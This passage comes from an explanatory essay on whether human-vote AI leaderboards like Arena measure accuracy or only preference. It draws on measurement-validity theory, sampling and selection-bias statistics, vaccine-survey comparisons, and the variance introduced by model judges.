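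This ranking measures length very well, but it could be backwards as a ranking of accuracy. If A makes a factual mistake in 20% of its answers and C in 5%, the judge ranks the least accurate model first every time, so repeating the run will never reveal the problem.

A second judge might not reveal it either. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity at opposite ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Agreement between two model judges built on similar data is therefore mostly evidence of reliability, since they may agree because both favor long answers. Agreement between a model judge and a team of fact-checkers would be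 better evidence of validity.

### Kinds of evidence

Testers have names for the main kinds of evidence, and each has a counterpart in preference rankings.

*Content validity* is the extent to which the tasks in a test are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. A law firm that wants an AI assistant could draw prompts at random from the questions its lawyers asked last year and have the lawyers vote on the answers. These votes would have high content validity for the firm's purpose. Collecting more votes doesn't make up for irrelevant tasks, so even a million votes on recipes and homework would lack content validity for the firm.

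*Criterion validity* is how well scores agree with an outside standard. If people vote on web pages built by AI models, a researcher can check whether the winning models also build more pages on which every button works. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish concurrent validity, where the criterion is available at about the same time as the scores, from predictive validity, where it comes later. A company that switches to a higher-ranked model and counts customer complaints three months afterwards is testing predictive validity.

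The criterion used to validate a test can be as doubtful as the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with this rating, the psychiatrist may be the one who is wrong. Expert panels that judge AI answers therefore deserve the same scrutiny as the voters.

*Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. If people vote on which answer is more accurate, and fact-checkers separately count the errors, the two rankings of models should be similar. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not agree strongly with measures of other constructs. If the same people also vote on which answer is friendlier, and the accuracy ranking matches the friendliness ranking as closely as it matches the error counts, the voters are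 probably basing both votes on one general impression.

Psychologists call this a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. They also reproduce 1934 data on schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word test had a reliability of only 0.28, but noise explains only some of the low correlation. Given the reliabilities of both measures, the correlation could have reached about 0.48 if they had captured the same trait. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily have taken their agreement as a sign of quality.

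### Four readings of one leaderboard

When model A stands above model B in a table, readers may draw any of four conclusions. Each one depends on a premise that the previous conclusion does not supply:

| What the reader concludes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| These voters preferred A | People voted honestly, and the site recorded their votes correctly |
| Users in general would prefer A | Other people, with other prompts, would choose much as the voters did |
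| A serves users better | What people prefer when they vote is what turns out to help them |
| A is more capable or more accurate | A's advantage comes from ability or accuracy, and not from something like tone |

The claim about these voters is closest to the data. Because scores follow average win rates, it means only that voters preferred A to its opponents more often than they preferred B to its opponents. They may still have preferred B when they compared the two directly.

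A ranking can apply to users in general even if its voters differ from the public, as long as the differences do not affect which model people choose. LMSYS expected most of its users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying the latest models, and warned that their prompts might not reflect specialised work. A hobbyist's taste in jokes may be much like anyone else's, but it is riskier to assume that a hobbyist would choose the same model as a nurse asking about dosage.

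Whether people prefer the answer that benefits them more depends on what they can see when they vote. Suppose someone who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks whether it's safe to use ibuprofen for a sore back. One answer warmly says to go ahead, while the other dryly explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of the drugs that treat it. The user may well vote for the warm answer within seconds. The vote would then correctly record the user's preference, even though the preferred answer serves them worse. Votes can also miss harm to people who never vote, since a user who gets help with something dangerous may be delighted with the answer. LMSYS acknowledged that its 2024 study assessed helpfulness and overlooked safety.

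A model that serves its users better may not be more capable. It may just explain the same facts more clearly or refuse fewer reasonable requests. And if people mostly ask for film recommendations, two models may split the votes evenly even though only one of them can debug a large program. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, whereas users care about the capability itself. Many people, for example, would like a model that can do their taxes, whatever its score on a mathematics benchmark.

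### If every visitor voted on every pair

The 427 models in Arena's text ranking of November 2026 form 90,951 pairs. If each of the platform's 10 million monthly visitors typed one prompt and voted on every pair, the site would have about 910 billion votes. This would remove all sampling uncertainty for these people, prompts and answers, so the confidence intervals would have no width.

The site would have an exact win rate for every pair of models, including pairs that visitors rarely see together today. These win rates would show whether preferences run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and so how much a single score per model leaves out.

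Visitors might check the answers and choose the more accurate one. Or they might choose whichever answer sounds more confident, and the more accurate models might happen to sound more confident. The table of wins and losses could be identical either way, so no analysis of that table could show how visitors chose.

If a developer released a model that was confident and often wrong, it would fall in the ranking with the first public and rise with the second. To predict which would happen, someone would need information from outside the table. They could check the facts in the winning answers, or show people the same facts in a confident and a hesitant tone. The 910 billion votes also don't measure what people who never visit the site would choose, or whether visitors would still be happy with their choices a week later.

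### Is preference itself the construct?

A defender of arenas can reply that all this asks the votes to measure something they were never supposed to measure. The argument has four parts:

1. An arena asks people which answer they prefer, and ranks models by preference.
2. A vote expresses the voter's preference.
3. For most of what people ask a chatbot, there is no standard of quality beyond what they prefer.
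4. So the votes measure the only quality there is to measure, and they are valid by definition.

The first premise is true of the question that arenas ask voters. The third is partly true. LMSYS pointed out that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist. If two birthday poems both scan, the better one may be the one the user prefers. But people also ask about drug interactions, tax deadlines and why a program crashes, and those questions have right answers regardless of what anyone prefers.

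The argument depends mostly on the second premise, where "preference" can mean either the answer someone picked after a quick look or the one they would pick after checking the facts and thinking it over. The user with the sore back prefers the warm answer in the first sense and, presumably, the dry one in the second.

If preference means the button press, votes are valid by definition. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a definition can make a criterion unquestionable. For example, someone who defines hunger as the number of hours since the last meal can measure it with a clock. But a researcher who wants to know how badly an animal needs food will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. Defining preference as a button press has the same drawback, since it makes the ranking immune to criticism by limiting it to a statement about which buttons people pressed.

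If "preference" means considered preference, a vote is only an indicator of it, and research must establish how good an indicator it is. "Considered" also needs a definition, because a person might choose one model after five minutes with a search engine and another after a month of daily use.

In 2024, LMSYS tried to show that the votes were good with evidence rather than by definition. It asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a sample of the same pairs and check the answers against outside sources, which took three to five minutes a pair. The students mostly agreed with the votes, so LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. Where the crowd agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other, LMSYS attributed the gap mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If votes were valid by definition, no sincere vote could be a mistake,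 and the students' judgments would have been irrelevant.

People also use rankings to judge more than preference. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) describes a common assumption that higher-ranked models are the most capable. The eight computer science researchers interviewed for the paper distrusted leaderboards but still treated them as rough guides for decisions. All eight favoured rankings based on human votes over fixed benchmarks. This evidence is thin because five of them knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand and the interviewers showed them examples. Still, a researcher choosing a model for an experiment wants to know how it will perform, and a definition of preference does not help with that.

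A defender can make a better case by dropping the words "by definition" and conceding that hasty votes are noisy, while arguing that haste need not favour any particular model. Suppose that A would win 60% of considered votes against B, but half of the actual voters click at random. A's win rate falls to 55% and its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 35, but A stays ahead. A defender can also question whether experts are the right standard. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the human sense of hot and cold, and later came to trust the thermometer more. Similarly, votes from millions of users might predict satisfaction better than the judgments of a few graduate students.

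Preference is worth measuring, and a company that wants customers to like its chatbot has good reason to consult a preference ranking. Whether the ranking also measures factual accuracy depends on the kinds of mistakes voters make. Random clicks don't change the order of the models, but when voters overlook errors, the ranking favors whichever model makes the errors that are hardest to notice. People came to trust thermometers over their own sensations because the readings were more regular, observers agreed on them, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. Votes would need similar evidence before anyone could prefer them to careful checking on questions of fact.

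### How often AI benchmarks make their case

Like arenas, many benchmarks leave such questions open. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models justify what they claim to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used an AI model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts discarded more and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445, covering what the benchmark was meant to test, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

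| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality that they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with benchmarks of similar qualities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned qualities on which researchers disagree, such as "harmlessness", so only about four papers in ten had a definition that the field widely accepts. The 53.4% figure is generous, because the reviewers counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The share with a serious test of validity must be smaller. The 16% figure is strikingly low, since error bars are easier to provide than evidence of validity. Arena does better than most of the field at reporting error bars.

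The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers had an average agreement of only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Preference rankings were not its main subject. Of the benchmarks it covered, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a correct one, while 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used model judges. LMSYS's 2024 paper doesn't have the word "benchmark" in its title or abstract, so the review's search would have missed it.

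Benchmarks with known correct answers also have this problem. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions, to be generally valid for what it contains, though some models probably saw the problems in training. They are more cautious about treating a high score as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each skill contributes.

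## When more votes do not reduce the error

Collecting more data narrows the confidence intervals of an arena or benchmark, even if nobody has shown what its scores measure. The extra data reduces sampling error but not systematic error, so how much closer the scores get to the quality a reader cares about depends on how much of their error comes from sampling.

### The two parts of the error

Suppose people vote between models A and B. Let $p$ be the share of votes that A would win in the long run, which is the target quantity. Let $q$ be the share that the reader would like to know, such as how often a panel would choose A after checking every fact. In $n$ actual votes, A wins a share $\hat p$. Its distance from $q$ splits in two:

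$$\hat p - q = (\hat p - p) + (p - q)$$

The first bracket is the luck of the sample, and the second is systematic error. To find the typical size of the whole, square both sides and average over many repeated samples. The luck averages out to zero, so the product of the two brackets disappears. What remains is the mean squared error:

$$E\left[(\hat p-q)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Only the last term contains $n$. More votes shrink it towards zero and leave the first term exactly as it was.

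Now suppose that voters pick A 53% of the time and a fully informed panel would pick A 48% of the time. On the rating scale, A leads by 21 points among the voters and trails by 14 with the panel, a gap of 35 points. The table gives the 95% interval around A's win rate, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) and the chance that the interval contains the panel's 48%:

| Votes | Interval, in percentage points | Typical error, in percentage points | Chance of containing 48% |
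|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.8 | 8.6 | 89% |
| 200 | ±6.9 | 6.1 | 71% |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 5.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 5.2 | 11% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | 5.0 | practically zero |

Going from 200 to 2,000 votes narrows the interval by two-thirds but reduces the typical error by only about a sixth. The chance of containing 48% falls because the interval shrinks around the wrong place. At 2,000 votes, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the panel's figure lies 4.5 standard errors from the voters'. The interval reaches only 1.96 standard errors each way. It can include 48% only if luck pulls the sample at least 2.5 standard errors towards the panel, which happens in about six samples out of a thousand. In general, the chance is approximately

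$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{|p-q|\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{|p-q|\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, this comes to 95% for any number of votes. If they differ at all, it eventually falls to zero. The intervals are doing their job throughout, since 95% of them contain the voters' 53% in every row of the table.

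More votes also make the wrong winner more certain. The panel prefers B, but A finishes ahead in about four out of five samples of 200 votes and in more than 99% of samples of 2,000. In about three-quarters of the samples of 2,000, the interval excludes a tie and puts A ahead.

In this example, 100 randomly chosen panel members voting once each would estimate the panel's preference with a typical error of 5.0 percentage points, the same as an unlimited number of ordinary votes. A slightly larger sample of the panel would therefore be more accurate than any number of ordinary votes.

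### Meng's identity and the vaccine surveys

The voters in that example lacked information. A sample can also go wrong because of who is in it, and in 2018 Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, published a formula for this kind of error. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ vote, and write $f$ for the fraction $n/N$. Let $Y$ be 1 for people who prefer A and 0 for everyone else, and let $R$ be 1 for people who vote and 0 for those who don't. The average among voters then misses the population average by

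$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y$$

The first step holds because the voters' average equals the population average of $RY$ divided by $f$. The second holds because the covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ times the standard deviations of $R$ and $Y$, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly the decision to vote is correlated with the opinion, and it stays close to zero in a random sample.

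A tiny correlation causes a large error when the population is large. Suppose a chatbot market has 100 million users and 50,000 of them vote. The square-root term is then about 45, and $\sigma_Y$ is about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.0022 puts the result 5 percentage points off. Nobody can calculate this correlation from the votes alone, because $R=1$ for every voter. The calculation also requires the population average, which has to come from an outside source.

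Vaccination records provided such a source in 2021. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with counts of first COVID-19 doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The survey company Ipsos ran one with the news site Axios, the Census Bureau ran another, and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the third through Facebook. All three came out too high:

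| Survey | Responses per round | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 percentage points |
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Census Bureau's intervals missed it in almost every round, and Facebook's were too narrow to see on a chart. Bradley and colleagues calculate that by April the Facebook survey estimated the national rate no better than a random sample of fewer than ten people would. The CDC's counts also have errors, but a 10% error would shift the May figure by only about six points, too little to explain the two large gaps.

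Adults without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook sample underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points. Its operators did not adjust for education. The Census Bureau adjusted for both education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. Matching a sample to the public on the characteristics a survey records therefore doesn't guarantee that it matches on the one that matters for the estimate.

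Election polls are a second case where the true answer is known. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's formula to a poll of 60,000 people before the 2024 US presidential election. The correlation between answering the poll and voting for Donald Trump was only −0.0044, but the 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted Trump's share only about as well as a random sample of 19 would have. The 85 respondents in Vermont did about as well as a random sample of 12, so Texas gained almost no accuracy from having fifty times as many respondents. In the states with the largest samples, the error exceeded ten standard errors. Some of the error came from respondents who never voted, and among confirmed voters the correlation was −0.0030.

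These figures are for the poll before its final weighting, which used the election result and removed most of the error. An arena has no equivalent result that it could use to correct its rankings.

### Levels and comparisons

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, objected to an earlier draft of the vaccine paper in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they designed it to detect sudden changes and compare places. They argue that it can do both with a biased sample as long as the bias stays roughly constant. Leaderboards are also used for comparison, so this defence matters more for AI rankings than one might expect from the original criticism.

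They tested it by ranking the states and measuring agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of states and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On 27 March 2021, the survey's ranking agreed only weakly with the CDC's. But the states had similar vaccination rates then, which made them hard to rank, and a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May the states' rates differed more, and the correlation had reached 0.8. Matching the survey's ranking that summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, which is far fewer than 250,000 but far more than ten.

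Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern when they used survey data to estimate different quantities. The Facebook survey's estimates of the US vaccination rate were typically as accurate as those from a random sample of 15 people, but its estimates of the change in that rate between survey rounds were as accurate as those from a random sample of about 10,000. In India, the equivalent sample sizes were 2 and about 1,900. The survey also estimated the difference between men's and women's vaccination rates much more accurately than either rate, though it underestimated the difference.

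A small model from Reinhart and Tibshirani shows that a survey's error can grow even when everybody stays as likely to respond as before. Half the population is keen on vaccines and the other half is wary. Wary people are always half as likely as keen people to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the keen half have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% have, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%, so the error has grown from 3 to 12 percentage points. The direction of the trend is right, but the estimated rise is 54 points and the true rise is 45.

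They also object to treating the data defect correlation as a general measure of quality, because the formula assumes that people's recorded answers are true. Suppose half the population is vaccinated, but an intimidating interviewer leads everyone in a perfectly random sample to say they are. Meng's formula would turn the 50-point error into a large "defect" in who was sampled, even though the sampling was flawless. Similarly, if arena voters miss factual errors, the formula can't distinguish the effect of those mistakes from the effect of having unrepresentative voters.

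The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The large surveys were nearly worthless for estimating the national rate but useful for several comparisons, because much of the error was the same on both sides of each comparison and canceled out. Whether errors cancel in an arena depends on whether they are similar for every AI model, which can't be determined from the number of votes.

### Model judges and the choice of judge

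When a model judges the outputs, the developer's choice of judge and instruction wording adds a source of error that no human arena has. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this effect by replacing Arena's human voters with three model judges, each given five versions of the instructions. Messing drew 4,676 English-language comparisons between 55 models from 100,000 public human votes, covering creative writing, persuasion, coding and factual questions. The judges scored every answer from 1 to 5 and separately picked the better answer in each pair, seeing the pair in both orders, for a total of 280,560 calls.

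Messing then imagined two analysts who want to estimate how often model judges agree with the human voters, averaged over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. That average is 38.9% when scores from 1 to 5 decide the winner. It is low partly because people declare many ties and the judges rarely match them. The naive analyst picks one combination at random, runs it on a sample of comparisons and computes the usual 95% interval. The careful analyst runs all 15 on the same sample and uses a statistical model that allows for differences between judges and between wordings.

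The naive interval contained the target in 93% of simulated draws with 100 comparisons, but in only 79% with 2,000. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval extended about two percentage points on each side of the estimate, so it would usually miss the target if the judge's agreement rate differed from the average by a little more than that. The careful analyst's intervals contained the target in at least 95% of draws throughout, and they stopped narrowing once differences between judges and wordings made up most of the remaining uncertainty.

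Coverage falls more slowly here than in the panel example, where it was almost zero by 2,000 votes. This is because the error in that example was fixed at 5 percentage points, while here it depends on which combination the analyst happens to draw, and some combinations lie close to the average.

Messing calls the approach "total evaluation error". It splits the variance of an average score into the contributions of each choice that went into it. In simplified form,

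$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording×judge}}}{VM}+\dots$$

for $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $M$ judges. An item is one answer or one pair of answers to be judged. Terms such as item×judge stand for disagreements that appear only in particular combinations, for instance when one judge is strict about medical questions and lenient about everything else. Adding items shrinks only the terms with $N$ underneath.

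The Arena data allow only a rough split, because Messing ran each combination once and at one setting for randomness. A more detailed one comes from AILuminate, a benchmark on which three judges decided whether 141 answers were safe:

| Source of variation in the safety score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items of the same hazard type | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
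| Judges responding differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The choice of judge and the judges' different responses to wording make up 56% of the variance, and adding items would not reduce either, but these shares can't be applied to other judges. In a smaller test on 24 of the items, the choice of judge accounted for 1.3% of the variance with one panel of three models. It accounted for 40.6% with a more capable panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose judges disagreed more.

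Averaging over judges and wordings makes the result steadier, but the evidence that it brings it closer to human voters is mixed. When judges scored answers from 1 to 5, their agreement with people rose from 67.0% for a single judge to 74.9% for the full set, counting only comparisons in which both the people and the judges named a winner. The full set named a winner less often, so some of the gain probably comes from leaving the hard cases undecided. Across all comparisons, including ties, agreement rose only from 40.5% to 41.6%. The rankings of the 55 models hardly changed either. Their rank correlation with the human ranking was between 0.86 and 0.91 for both single judges and full sets, and the differences could be due to chance.

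Messing says that the method addresses reliability. Whether the judges are right and whether the items cover the construct are "validity questions that require external ground-truth data". If all three judges overrate confident answers, their average score will be stable but will overrate those answers too. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with model judges can produce high-confidence rankings that are mostly noise. One of their checks measures how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from the criteria it was given. They found severe inconsistencies on Arena-Hard Auto, one such benchmark.

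### Labels from an unrepresentative sample

Selection has the same effect on human ratings of AI answers as it had on the vaccine surveys. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which participants rated 68,371 language model responses from 1 to 100. Participants also chose which response to continue with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the others 54.1. Because every response has a rating, Kawano and colleagues could compare any sample with the true averages.

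They then drew samples in which a chosen response was only about half as likely to appear as a rejected one, and analysed them as if they were random. This imitates a company that mostly reviews conversations in which something went wrong. Conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's curiosity. When the samples contained 5% of all responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample had a magnitude of about 0.03. By Meng's formula, this correlation produces an error of about an eighth of a standard deviation in the average rating.

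The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. Kawano and colleagues set the strength of the selection to match the bias of a typical opt-in online survey, so the result did not require an extreme case.

A model judge could not correct the distortion in the sample. Its scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the participants' own ratings differed by 28, so its scores reflected little of the difference that had caused the distortion. Methods that correct a judge with a few human labels, such as the one from Sargent and colleagues, require the probability that each item would be labeled, which a complaints department doesn't have for conversations nobody complained about.

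The demonstration concerns average satisfaction and provides little evidence about the order of competing models. If dissatisfied users are overrepresented to the same degree for every model, all the averages fall, but the order may stay the same.

### When more votes do help

Extra votes are worth having as long as sampling is the larger part of the error. Setting the two terms of the mean squared error equal gives the point at which it stops being so:

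$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-q)^2}$$

For a nearly even match, this number is 100 votes if voters and panel differ by 5 percentage points, 625 if they differ by 2, and 2,500 if they differ by 1. So when voters agree closely with the panel, thousands of votes on a single pair can still bring the estimate closer to the quality of interest.

Few pairs on Arena have that many votes. The leader of the text ranking in November 2026 had 4,273 votes, so at most 42 of its 426 possible pairings can have reached even 100. Adding votes to a pairing that has few also helps by directly testing a comparison that the fit otherwise infers from results against other models, as happened when LMSYS brought back the retired GPT-4.

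New votes can reduce systematic error if they come from people missing from the earlier votes. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users are casual users, who choose A over B 55% of the time, and 30% are programmers, who choose A only 40% of the time. The whole user base then chooses A 50.5% of the time. A site where only casual users vote will settle on 55%, which is 4.5 percentage points too high. After 10,000 votes, its interval would be ±1.0 points. Another 10,000 votes from casual users would narrow the interval to ±0.7 points but leave the 4.5-point error unchanged.

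If 500 randomly chosen programmers vote instead, and the site gives their votes 30% of the weight, the estimate settles at 50.5%. The interval widens to ±1.5 because so much of the weight rests on only 500 votes. A reader who judges rankings by the width of their intervals would prefer the less accurate estimate because its interval is narrower.

With model judges, the equivalent is adding a different judge. For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single judge and wording, at nine times the cost. With the same three judges, using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A new judge helps most if it comes from a different developer and has different biases, since averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges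 share.

If a developer tests 50 versions of a model privately and publishes the one that scores best, that version was probably both good and lucky. New votes correct for the luck. In a reply to critics, Arena estimated the resulting boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. This is right about luck, but if the version won because it suits the voters' weaknesses, new votes will not correct its score, because the new voters will have those weaknesses too.

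### Errors that all models share

The comparisons between states worked because similar errors cancel, and the same is true of AI models. Let $\theta_i$ be the score that model $i$ would get from the fully informed panel, and let $\delta_i$ be its systematic error, so that votes settle on $\beta_i=\theta_i+\delta_i$. The difference between two models is then

$$\beta_i-\beta_j=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+(\delta_i-\delta_j)$$

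If every model has the same error, the last bracket is zero for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so an error common to all models doesn't affect the published scores once the site has fixed their average. Different errors change the gap between two models' scores, and they reverse the order if they favour the weaker model by more than the true gap.

Take three models for which the panel's scores would be 1,520, 1,500 and 1,440, and suppose that voters reward a pleasant tone:

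| Model | Panel's score | All models equally pleasant (+30 each) | Models differ in tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,520 | 1,550 | 1,530 (+10) |
| B | 1,500 | 1,530 | 1,545 (+45) |
| C | 1,440 | 1,470 | 1,470 (+30) |

Equal bonuses don't change the gaps between models. With unequal bonuses, B overtakes A, because its tone earns 35 points more and it was only 20 behind. C's bonus is 20 points larger than A's, which is too little to close a gap of 80. Unequal errors therefore distort the ranking most when models' scores are close. On Arena's text ranking, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026, so a modest difference in how voters respond to tone could reorder the whole group. Such a difference is much less likely to account for a gap of 200 points or more.

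Some shared errors do not add a constant bonus. Random clicking, for example, shrinks every gap between scores but keeps their order. More votes can restore the lost precision, but the gaps stay too small.

Cancellation works on random error as well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing language models question by question on the same test, because this detects smaller differences than comparing their overall averages. The reason is in the variance of a difference:

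$$\mathrm{Var}(X_A-X_B)=\mathrm{Var}(X_A)+\mathrm{Var}(X_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_A,X_B)$$

When a question is hard for both models, both scores fall. This makes their covariance positive, so the difference between them varies less. An arena has this advantage automatically because both models answer the same prompt for the same person. A voter's bad mood, a badly worded prompt or an impossible request affects both answers.

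Having the same voter compare two answers to the same prompt does not remove a bias that favors one of the answers. If the voter likes long answers and model A writes twice as much as model B, A still has an advantage. The same preference would be harmless if both models wrote at equal length. A bias can change the order when it treats models differently, because of who votes, what they ask or how the answers look, so asking only whether voters are biased is too broad a check on a ranking.

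## Whose votes and which prompts

Arena's voters are people who chose to visit the site and then chose to vote, and they also write the prompts. Other AI users may have different tastes and ask different questions.

### Who votes, and on what

LMSYS expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In January 2024, it found that 77% of its conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with no other language reaching 2%. The share in English soon fell. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, most of them from 2024. About 57% concerned English prompts, 11% Chinese and 9% Russian.

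The data identify voters by a scrambled network address, so one identifier can represent a whole household or office. The most active 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes, or about 69 votes each, compared with an average of about three across all identifiers.

Voting is voluntary. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that people may be more likely to vote when an answer suits their tastes. Suppose users split evenly between models A and B, but those who prefer A vote 20% of the time and those who prefer B vote 15% of the time. A then wins 57% of the votes and leads by 50 points. Unequal turnout multiplies the odds of winning by the ratio of the two turnout rates, here four to three, and it does so however many votes come in. (This is a simple case of the selection error in Meng's formula.)

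The prompts lean towards the interests of people who build software. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 53 topics, and found that about 30% of the prompts were about software and AI. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these, though the two answers often barely differed. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a popular trick question for chatbots. The lean towards software can distort the ranking much more than the greetings, which account for under 1% of the votes.

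The gap between two models depends on what people ask. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a model judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of nearly 600 points and 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, but the difference is too large to be chance. GPT-4's lead would therefore be much larger on a site used mostly by programmers than on one used mostly by film fans.

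The order of the models can also change by topic. Jung and colleagues compared each topic's ranking of the models with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

Some of this is noise. An average topic has about 2,600 votes, which leaves each of the 53 models with fewer than 100, so chance would pull the correlations below 1. Data processing had the lowest correlation of all 53 topics, so chance probably lowered it further. The result for MiniMax M1 is much harder to attribute to chance. It won 138 votes and lost 30 in mathematics, and its win rate there differed from its win rate on other topics by more than eight standard errors. It ranked first in mathematics but 19th overall, so the overall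 ranking is a poor guide for someone choosing a mathematics tutor.

### When one score hides a disagreement

Suppose half of all users choose A over B 80% of the time, and the other half choose B over A 80% of the time. A wins half of the votes, so the two models get the same score, just as they would if every user were indifferent. The difference should still matter to a company that serves these users, because they would prefer the model they were given 80% of the time if the company gave each half its preferred model, but only 50% of the time if it gave everyone A.

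The two situations are hard to tell apart in Arena's data because, as Fradkin and colleagues note, each prompt receives only one vote, so the data don't show whether a second person would have judged the same two answers differently. Jung and colleagues faced this problem with political and historical disputes. In 81 votes that had a winner and where only one answer took a side, that answer won 54% of the time (interval 44% to 65%). Voters may not have cared whether an answer took a side, or two camps may each have rewarded the side they agreed with.

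With three models, disagreement can produce a stranger result. Take three groups of voters, equal in size, who always vote for the model they prefer:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins two-thirds of the votes against B. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Social choice theorists, who study ways of combining people's preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

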